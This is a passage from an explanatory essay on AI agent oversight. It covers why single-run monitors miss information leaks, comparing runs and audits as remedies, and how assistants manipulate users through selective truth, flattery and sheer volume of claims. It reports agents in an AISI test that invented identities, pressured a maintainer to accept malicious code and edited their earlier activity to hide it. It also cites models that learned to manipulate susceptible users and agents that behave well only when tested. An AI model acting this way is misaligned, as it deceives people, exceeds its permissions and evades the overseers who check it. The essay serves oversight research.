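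The salary rule is a case of noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an outsider can observe. An assistant complies if it offers every freelance designer $40 regardless of the salaries. That assistant could have sent the $40 email, so the email alone can't prove a violation. Two runs are enough if their inputs differ only in the salary and the assistant offers $40 in one and $55 in the other. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if at most k finite runs are enough to prove any violation. For an assistant that doesn't choose at random, the salary rule is 2-safety. Some hyperproperties have no such k. For example, if the average response time over all runs must stay below one second, no finite set of slow runs proves a violation, because enough fast runs could still bring the average down.

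Several familiar requirements have the same two-run form.

| Requirement | What changes between the runs | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The applicant's race | The decision |
| Use of data only for its stated purpose | Data the purpose doesn't cover | What the agent discloses |
| No flattery | The opinion the user expresses | The agent's verdict on a factual claim |
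| Same behavior whether or not watched | Signs that somebody is watching | The agent's actions |

### The scheduling assistant

Pandey and colleagues illustrate the second of these with an assistant that schedules a team meeting. The user allows it to share which hours are free, but not why the others are busy. The assistant offers slot 10 if a certain busy hour holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if that hour holds a confidential interview. Both slots are free in either case, so each offer is fine by itself. But someone who knows the assistant's habits could infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

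The requirement on the set S of the assistant's possible runs is

∀t, t′ ∈ S: low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the request and its declared purpose, hi(t) is the sensitive context (the full calendar), and obs(t) is what the assistant discloses. D extracts the part of the context that the purpose covers, the list of free and busy hours. α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given. In words, if two runs have the same request and the same free hours, the assistant must disclose the same things in both.

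Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that receives one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this requirement:

1. Take any run t, and imagine an assistant whose only possible run is t.
2. The only comparison available is between t and itself, and the disclosures match, so this assistant complies.
3. An alarm on t would therefore be a false alarm, so the monitor must stay silent.
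4. Since t could be any run, the monitor never raises an alarm.

The proof assumes nothing about how the monitor decides, so more memory or a better model wouldn't help. But it depends on the word "never". Suppose the assistant writes, "She can't do nine because she is interviewing your replacement." An alarm would be false for an assistant that writes this whatever the calendar contains, but nobody is likely to run such an assistant. The manager could also ban the assistant from giving reasons, which is a rule about single runs. The theorem matters for disclosures that look ordinary, like slot 11.

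Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures how much a single run can reveal. Let P₀ be the distribution of runs when nothing leaks and P₁ the distribution when something does. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of harmless runs it allows. For any monitor that receives one run,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a compliant assistant offers slots 10 and 11 equally often, while a leaking one offers slot 11 exactly when there is an interview. If there is an interview half the time, the distance is 0 and no monitor can do better than guessing. If there is one 80% of the time, the distance is 0.3 and the best possible monitor scores 65%.

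The two-run requirement adds nothing if the assistant has no choice about what to disclose. For example, the manager could require the assistant to always offer the earliest free slot. A rule filter can enforce this if the state includes the free hours, and two runs with the same free hours then lead to the same offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that in such cases the whole policy reduces to a requirement on single runs. However, the rule over-blocks, because the assistant can no longer offer a later slot that suits everyone better.

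### Agents that choose at random

A language model's replies usually involve some randomness, so the assistant might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next by chance. The two-run requirement would forbid even choosing between the slots by a fair coin toss, which reveals nothing. Requiring only that the same replies be possible with or without an interview would be too lenient, because an assistant could then offer slot 11 in 90% of runs when there is an interview and in 10% when there isn't.

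Pandey and colleagues therefore compare probabilities. For every disclosure y and any two reasons h and h′ for the busy hour,

P(y | low, D, h) = P(y | low, D, h′).

A single run can't show whether an agent meets a requirement that compares runs. For any disclosure, there is a compliant agent and a leaking agent that both sometimes produce it, and when they do, the monitor receives the same input from both. More runs provide better evidence but never certainty, because a compliant agent could produce the same results by chance, just as a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails.

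*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) states a version that lets the two distributions differ by at most δ for every context and every pair of secrets. The comparison uses the raw output, so it covers a secret that the agent has encoded or paraphrased, but nobody can test every context.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the leak gets smaller. Xu proves that detecting a difference of ε between the distributions takes on the order of 1/ε² runs with each secret. By a standard formula, an auditor testing at the 5% significance level needs about 385 runs with each reason to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in offers of slot 11. For a rise from 50% to 51%, the auditor needs about 39,000 runs with each.

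### Leaks caused by blocking

A filter can even create a leak. Suppose the assistant picks a free slot at random, and the manager adds a rule against offering a slot next to a confidential interview. The filter blocks slot 10 only when there is an interview beside it, so an outsider who asks several times and is never offered slot 10 can guess that there is an interview next to it.

Removing some of a system's runs can break a hyperproperty, though Schneider notes that it never breaks a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If only the runs that output the secret bit remain, the output reveals it. Ending the run isn't a safe fallback either, because an attacker can learn something from the fact that it stopped, as *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) points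 out.

### Six guards and nine judges

Pandey and colleagues also asked which existing guards could detect such violations. They divided authorization failures into eight classes and examined human approval of each tool call, along with five research systems: Task Shield, RTBAS, CaMeL, Fides and SAFEFLOW.

| Guard | What it checks | Classes covered, of 8 | Compares runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each call | The current action | 0 | No |
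| Task Shield | The action against the user's task | 1 | No |
| RTBAS | Data labels and dependencies | 3 | No |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and permissions | 5 | No |
| Fides | Confidentiality and integrity labels | 7 | No |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 | No |

All six guards miss the class that requires comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues credited each guard with everything its published design could support and didn't run any of them, so the real systems may cover fewer classes.

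They then gave the scheduling example to nine language models, in ten variants with three repetitions each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in three of 30 cases, but also in one of 30 harmless controls. All nine always blocked an obvious violation, in which the agent forwarded data to an outsider. When the models received both runs side by side, eight flagged the leak in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17.

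The first result was nearly certain in advance, because the individual actions contain no evidence of a leak. The second shows that most of the models can make the comparison when given a suitable pair of runs. In practice, the hard part is obtaining the second run.

### Tracking labels within one run

One reply is that a guard can track the secret instead of comparing runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which Microsoft built for this purpose. Like Tether, Fides propagates labels as data moves, and it blocks a call that would send data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

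If the assistant reads the full calendar, its whole context becomes confidential, and a simple version of this check blocks every later offer. Fides reduces the problem by storing confidential results in variables that the main model can't read. As in CaMeL, a separate model without tools handles the hidden data, and it can answer questions about that data in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight slots carries at most three. That limits the leak from one request, but 100 requests with eight-slot answers could still leak up to 300 bits.

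Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking stops secret data from flowing directly into a public output. It doesn't stop an outsider from inferring something from which tools the agent calls, or in what order. They say that to prevent this too, the system would essentially have to forbid any tool that may write public data once the agent has used one that may read secrets, but few useful assistants could work under that rule.

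Labels do have the advantage that a history monitor can keep them without access to a second run.

### Running the agent again

Running the system again with a different secret provides the missing comparison. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of it running side by side. For the scheduling assistant, a monitor would watch two copies given the same free hours but different reasons, and the bad event would be a difference between their offers.

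Xu tested this with a simulated assistant that serves several customers. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant sometimes answers with another customer's. The second run changes the other customer's data, so a leaked answer changes too. Nine language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, acted as monitors, though some conditions used only six or seven. The table gives their average balanced accuracy.

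| What the monitor received | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct answer | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to predict the second run. The predicted answer matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. It was usually wrong because the model repeated the answer it had already been given. A stronger model than these fairly old ones would do no better with one run, because Xu built the test so that leaked and correct answers had the same distribution.

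The remedy worked less reliably for flattery, where the second run reversed the user's stated opinion. Average accuracy with both runs and a rule was 83.9%, but one model stayed at 50%.

The monitor also needs a definition of which differences matter. In another test, the assistant could leak through either the requested detail or a passing remark. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks in the remark. Monitors that flagged any difference caught 90.4% of leaks in the remark, but they also flagged 75.7% of harmless traffic because the assistant phrases things differently each time.

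Some defenses against hidden instructions already run an agent twice during use. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats each decision with outside content rewritten so that it has less power to direct the agent, and blocks a tool call if it disappears in the repeat. *MELON* (2025) instead replaces the user's task with a neutral one and treats a tool call that still appears as a sign of an attack. AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in its tests, but it roughly doubled token use and reduced the agent's usefulness by about 3%. Attackers who could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent running on Gemini 2.5.

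AttriGuard keeps the two runs comparable by giving the second run the first run's earlier steps, and it accepts calls that are nearly the same. Neither choice would suit a check for leaks, because the earlier steps may already reflect the secret and the leak may be a small difference, such as slot 11 instead of slot 10.

Running the agent again requires access that a filter lacks. Someone must be able to restart the agent, substitute a plausible secret and keep the second run from sending real emails. Each substitution tests only one pair of secrets. Xu adds that an agent that recognizes tests may behave well only during them, which is a particular problem for the requirement that it behave the same whether or not anybody is watching.

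The second run is more useful if it produces the reply. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, run a program once for each level of secrecy. The public output comes from a copy that never receives the secrets, so that output can't depend on them. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, extend the method to cases where the policy permits some release, as it does with the free hours. Pandey and colleagues describe an equivalent method for agents that generates each disclosure from the permitted data alone. It requires an extra run, and the reply lacks whatever the other data would have added.

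For the scheduling assistant, this could be a calendar tool that returns only free and busy hours. A rule filter can block every other way of reading the calendar, so it enforces the two-run requirement through a stricter rule about single actions. The assistant then can't suggest moving an unimportant meeting, because it can't tell which meetings are unimportant. The method also works only if the secret can be separated from the data the agent needs. A firm can remove race from a job application, but names and addresses may still indicate it.

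### Auditing many runs

A monitor could instead wait for suitable pairs of runs to occur in ordinary use. It would have to store past runs and compare each new one with them, so its memory use and running time would grow, as *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) notes. Two weeks with the same request and the same free hours may also never occur. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) shows that, for some requirements, observation alone can never lead to a verdict, and proposes generating the missing runs.

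An auditor can generate the runs to compare in an experiment, without access to the system's code. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proves that a secret input interferes with a public output exactly when the input has a causal effect on the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Auditors can therefore test for interference with the ordinary methods of experimental science. One of the paper's examples is a study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for characteristically black names produced more ads containing the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names.

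They recommend the permutation test, which needs no model of the system's internal workings. Suppose an auditor runs the scheduling assistant eight times, four with each reason for the busy hour. It offers slot 11 in all four runs with the interview and slot 10 in the other four. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the offers this cleanly. If the reason had no effect, the probability of a split this clean would be 2/70, or about 3%.

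Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes and found no leak, which puts the rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a significant leak, but when they read the replies, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots under both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear more often under one condition.

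Xu made a similar mistake in the first version of the benchmark. The leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could do better than chance without comparing runs. Two language models had checked all 40 test cases and found nothing wrong.

An audit assesses a model's general behavior but can't stop a particular email. The firm would also have to repeat the audit whenever the model or its instructions changed.

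## Manipulation through permitted messages

Comparing runs can reveal that an assistant's messages depend on a secret, but it helps less when the harm depends on who reads them. Suppose the small firm services office equipment and lets the assistant answer customers' emails. A shop owner asks whether to pay for maintenance by the month or by the year. The assistant replies, "The annual contract costs $120 less than paying monthly for a year." This is true, and the firm wants customers to know it. But customers can't cancel an annual contract, and the shop owner plans to close in three months. She signs and pays for nine months of maintenance she can't use.

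The manager's rules about files, attachments and payments don't apply to this email. Whether the assistant manipulated the shop owner depends on what it knew about her plans, why it left out the cancellation terms, and what she would have decided if it had included them.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and undue influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make the person's decisions worse or less their own. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs. A guilt trip can be manipulative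 without being deceptive, because it may not create any false belief.

Undue influence is a legal term for pressure from someone who holds a position of trust or power, such as a carer who talks a patient into changing a will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a similar case in which a physician makes it clear that he or she would be upset if a patient refused a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the physician. The philosophers who devised the example count it as manipulation, somewhere between persuasion and coercion.

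Philosophers don't agree on what all manipulation has in common. Some theories say it bypasses or undermines reason, often because the influence is hidden. This fits subliminal advertising but not a teenager who openly nags for a phone. Others treat manipulation as trickery, which covers false beliefs and misplaced guilt but not nagging. A third group treats it as pressure, which covers nagging but not tricks. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation can't be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions, and that an action is manipulative to the extent that it resembles typical cases.

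That would make an exact rule hard to write, but an approximate rule could still be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, argues that an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against the worst forms of manipulation.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is harm that results from the decision. Either can occur without the other.

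| | The person ends up better off | The person ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Good evidence persuades a smoker to quit | Good evidence persuades somebody to cook a child a healthy meal, but the child is allergic to it |
| Manipulation | A friend uses guilt to stop somebody returning to an abusive partner | An agent uses fear to sell somebody a harmful supplement |

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) explains Google DeepMind's work on manipulation by contrasting a model that gives facts to improve someone's health with one that uses fear to damage it. These examples belong in the top left and bottom right cells, where process and outcome are both good or both bad. The shop owner's case is harder to place because she received a true and relevant fact but lost money by acting on it.

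A rule aimed at outcomes would have to predict them for each person. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. They recommend focusing on the process, partly because people agree more about which methods are wrong. But they admit that the methods are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

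### Why a rule about messages falls short

The argument that a rule filter can't state the wrong in manipulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule filter makes the same decision whenever it receives the same message and the same state.
2. The same true message can inform one person and mislead another.
3. The state doesn't contain everything that makes the difference.
4. Therefore, for some messages, the filter must either allow a manipulative use or block an informative one.

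The first premise follows from what a rule filter is. The second holds for at least three reasons. An omission may matter to only one listener, as the cancellation terms mattered to the shop owner. Timing also matters, since a customer with a week to decide can ask about the terms, while one who reads the message ten minutes before the offer ends can't. Finally, the speaker's aim matters. An assistant may mention the saving because the customer asked about price, or because it is trying to sell as many annual contracts as possible and has learned that mentioning the terms loses sales.

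The third premise is the easiest to challenge, since the firm can add facts to the state. It could require every email that quotes the annual price to include the cancellation terms, which would have protected the shop owner. But she might instead have needed to know that the contract excludes her model of copier, or that the firm plans to cut its monthly price in May. The list of facts that could matter to somebody has no obvious end, and an email that included them all would be too long to read. Even a balanced selection of facts steers people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food for its effect on their health instead of its taste.

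The state partly captures timing because the filter has a clock, but it doesn't include whether the customer is tired, grieving or frightened unless she has said so. It may also include the assistant's aim if somebody wrote that into its instructions, but the instructions won't show a tendency acquired in training. Testing for such a tendency again requires a comparison with another run, to see whether the assistant would have mentioned the terms if they had helped the sale.

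Like a message, an invoice payment can be harmless or harmful depending on facts outside the action itself. People can still write rules about payments because the missing facts usually exist in some record that the firm could connect to the filter. No such record exists of what a customer already believes or what she would infer from a sentence.

Like the earlier theorems, the conclusion rules out only an exact rule. How well an approximate one works differs from one tactic to another.

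### Selective truth

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chatbot that states only true facts but chooses which ones. Its user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are. In each round, she voices an opinion, and is more likely to voice the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot looks at two news items and reports one. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming the chatbot picked the item at random.

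Each item has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false view. An impartial chatbot would therefore report misleading items 40% of the time. A flattering one reports an item that supports whatever the user just said, if either of them does. When she voices the false view, at least one item supports it with probability

1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

An impartial chatbot would report items suggesting that vaccines are dangerous 60% of the time if they were dangerous and 40% of the time if they were safe. The flattering chatbot favors such items as long as the user keeps voicing the false view that vaccines are dangerous. Its reports are true, but if she takes it to be impartial, each one multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes over 99% sure of the false view once she has seen 12 more reports for it than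 against it.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of flattery. A flattering chatbot limited to true statements seriously misled fewer users than one that could invent facts, but more than an impartial chatbot did. A rule that blocks false statements would allow everything it said. A better rule would require the chatbot to report all the relevant items of information. This solves the problem in the model, where there are only two, but in reality there may be hundreds, and someone has to decide which ones to report and in what order.

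Experiments with people suggest that requiring a model to be truthful makes it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to lie in one study and told it to use only accurate arguments in another.

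| Instruction to the model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | Clearly false claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade, with lying allowed | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Persuade using only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

The instruction removed more than 60% of the harmful effect and little or none of the useful one. The remaining 4.6 points could come from selective use of true facts or from the false claims that were left, and the study can't separate the two. The result may also overstate how well the remedy works, because about nine in ten of the theories were false and there were few true facts to cite in their favor, whereas a firm selling annual contracts has plenty. The model could also follow the instruction more or less well, whereas a filter would have to check each claim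 itself, which is simple for a price in the ledger but requires a learned judge for most claims about the world.

### Flattery over weeks

A single compliment does little harm, but some people have developed strange and dangerous beliefs after a chatbot agreed with them for weeks. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut ties with his family. A support group has documented almost 300 similar cases. Such reports can't show how often the chatbot was the cause, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

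The model does show how flattery could reinforce a false belief. A user who leans slightly towards the belief is more likely to voice it, the reply strengthens it, and the user becomes more likely to voice it again. Chandra and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that invented facts at random instead of choosing them to please the user. The random chatbot misled fewer users at every level tested. The extra harm therefore came from matching replies to the user's opinions throughout the conversation.

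In another version, the user was warned that the chatbot might be flattering her, and she estimated how much from its behavior. She became falsely certain less often than without the warning, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence she convicts nobody. The prosecutor then designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those it implicates are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works.

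A rule filter can block specific gushing phrases or end a session after an hour. A history monitor can also limit the hours per week or count how often the assistant agrees with the user. But an assistant should agree often with a user who is often right. If she is right nine times out of ten, an honest assistant and a flatterer differ in only one reply in ten, and a monitor that counts agreement can't identify which reply that should be.

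### False urgency

Rules do better against false urgency. If the assistant writes, "Only two contracts are left at this price", a filter can check that number against the firm's records and block the email if they differ. The manager could also require claims about deadlines and shortages to use a template that fills in the date or number from the records. Neither rule would catch a vague line such as "I'd hate for you to regret this", which contains nothing to check.

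The firm can also make the urgency real. If the discount ends every midnight and returns every morning, each warning that it is about to end is true. A rule that checks the price history would catch this, but a rule about a single, genuine deadline would be harder to write. A reminder sent three days ahead helps the customer plan. The same words sent an hour ahead, to a customer who has twice asked for time to talk to her business partner, may be an attempt to prevent that conversation. The manager could require three days' notice of every deadline, but customers who would have welcomed a last-minute reminder would then not get one.

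### Counting manipulative cues

A filter could instead look for wording that manipulators tend to use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well such wording predicts whether manipulation succeeds. It reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example about a policy or how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some then talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while others read cards that favored one side. The model always had a hidden goal. It was instructed to use specific manipulative cues in one condition, while in the other it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive or invent facts. Afterwards participants gave their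 opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The policies were real, but the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Participants' opinions and actions on policy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, though both conditions changed more opinions than the cards did. In finance, however, the tested model strengthened existing opinions more often when instructed to use the cues. In health, without that instruction, it strengthened them less often than the cards did.

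Among the individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief, while turning people against an outside group and making them doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting, in which case fear didn't cause the smaller change in belief.

A filter that blocked every cue would still prevent process harm, which Akbulut and colleagues consider wrong whether or not the attempt to manipulate works. But the number of messages it blocked would be a poor measure of how much influence it prevented, because the model could change people's minds without the cues.

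### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a neutral chat on another topic.

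The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still changed opinions more than they did. The models also outperformed professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. No person's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

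Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The researchers also tested an AI limited to about the same message length and response time as a debater.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before a reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
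|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI with human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The amount of information probably explains this result. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But this is a correlation between group averages, and because the restriction changed both length and speed, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

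In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity raised it by about 7p.

This was not necessarily manipulation, since someone who changes their mind after hearing 37 accurate facts may simply have learned something. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to changes of opinion as accurate ones, and participants mostly failed to notice them. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the other side had lied was only 0.05. The effects also faded, though they may last long enough for a campaign close to an election. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers' and debaters' effects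 were no longer detectable.

### What a cap on messages would change

The restricted AI's results are strong evidence that rules can limit influence. When its messages were limited to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. A rule filter could impose these limits by blocking any message that is longer than, say, 60 words or sent less than 90 seconds after the last one. It would need only the proposed message and the time, and wouldn't have to interpret the text.

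However, the capped AI was still about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters who had done seven hours of live practice. These coached debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points compared with a neutral chat. The cap removed the AI's advantage over them, but the AI kept a level of influence that most firms would hesitate to use on every customer. The cap also applies to each conversation separately, so a company running 10,000 copies of an AI can reach far more people than a debater, who can hold only a few conversations at once. Limiting the total influence across conversations would require a shared counter, which has its own problems.

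The cap also doesn't affect the content of the messages. The sentence that misled the shop owner has 12 words. An agent can also flatter somebody for weeks with short, infrequent messages, and it could put the rest of its case in an attachment unless the cap covered attachments too.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a study of why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories, gives another reason for caution. People who believed a theory discussed it with a model that argued against it, and each version of the conversation changed one feature. The results of the first of two experiments follow, with belief again on a scale from 0 to 100.

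| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 points |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Participants warned that the model would try to persuade them | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

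This is consistent with the result with the debaters. Halving the length reduced the number of claims by only a third, while the cap reduced it by two-thirds. The comparisons could also detect only a loss of more than half the standard effect. Together, the studies suggest that a mild cap may do little and that a severe one works by limiting how much information gets through.

In that case a severe cap also weakens good arguments. The conversations in *Just the Facts* moved people away from conspiracy theories, and a cap can't distinguish them from conversations that promote such theories. The cap is a nuisance in ordinary work too. A customer who needs 1,100 words of instructions for repairing a copier would receive them in about 20 messages over half an hour. The firm could exempt repair instructions, but then the filter would have to recognise them.

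### Warnings and disclosures

A filter can also require users to see a warning before a conversation begins. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this with 3,208 Americans. They warned participants that people can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in political opinions by about 48%. Telling participants which side the model would argue for, in addition to the warning, made no significant difference.

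A reduction of half is large for a warning of one short paragraph, and participants' general trust in AI didn't fall measurably. But participants read the warning once, just before a short conversation, and customers who see it every day may stop reading it. Orchinik and Rand also didn't test whether the warning made people resist sound advice.

More detailed disclosure had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw a screen that named the manipulative tactics in the model's replies, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of the other participants. A simple filter can't produce such explanations because they require identifying the tactics first. The researchers also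 knew the hidden incentive because they had designed it, whereas a firm may not know that its assistant has one.

### Invented identities

Deception can also be a step towards another goal. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed them access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

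In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test. AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic.

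Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible by legitimate means, but agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI warns that the conditions were unusual and that it is unclear when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

A filter that checks one comment at a time would probably allow a comment supporting a code change, because it is an ordinary message. The deception was that a single agent wrote as several people. A history monitor with a record of the agent's accounts could block a second identity in the same discussion. A simpler rule against posting messages or creating accounts would have prevented the whole episode. It would still have let agents download tools, which was why AISI had opened internet access. AISI is now adding finer controls on network access.

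That rule doesn't interfere much with a test where the agent has no reason to write to anybody. The small firm can't use it, because writing to customers is part of the assistant's job. The firm could still restrict the assistant to one named account that identifies it as an AI. This would stop the assistant from inventing identities, but not from sending a misleading email under its own name.

### How European law defines the harm

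The European Union's AI Act also bans some manipulation, but its test depends largely on the consequences. Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Under a 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, the technique had to impair somebody's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and do so in a way likely to cause significant harm.

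A court or regulator can investigate these conditions afterwards, using the whole conversation, the person's testimony and perhaps the company's internal documents. A filter has to allow or block the message before the person reads it. One of the draft's conditions also depends on what the person would have decided without the manipulation, which means comparing the conversation with one that never took place. Even if a lawyer could apply the article correctly to every case, nobody could turn it into a condition on the text of an email.

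The threshold of significant harm also leaves out much of what El-Sayed and colleagues count as process harm. If an assistant uses guilt to sell each of a million people a $5 service they don't want, nobody loses much, but together they lose $5 million. Akbulut and colleagues cite this kind of accumulation as one reason to measure smaller harms. They also argue that developers need to measure manipulative behavior itself, because there are no real consequences to examine before a product is released.

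### Learning to please

An assistant can become manipulative without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports that models trained on the approval of simulated users learned to manipulate those users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate that 2% while treating the others normally. An auditor who tested such a model with typical users would probably find nothing wrong.

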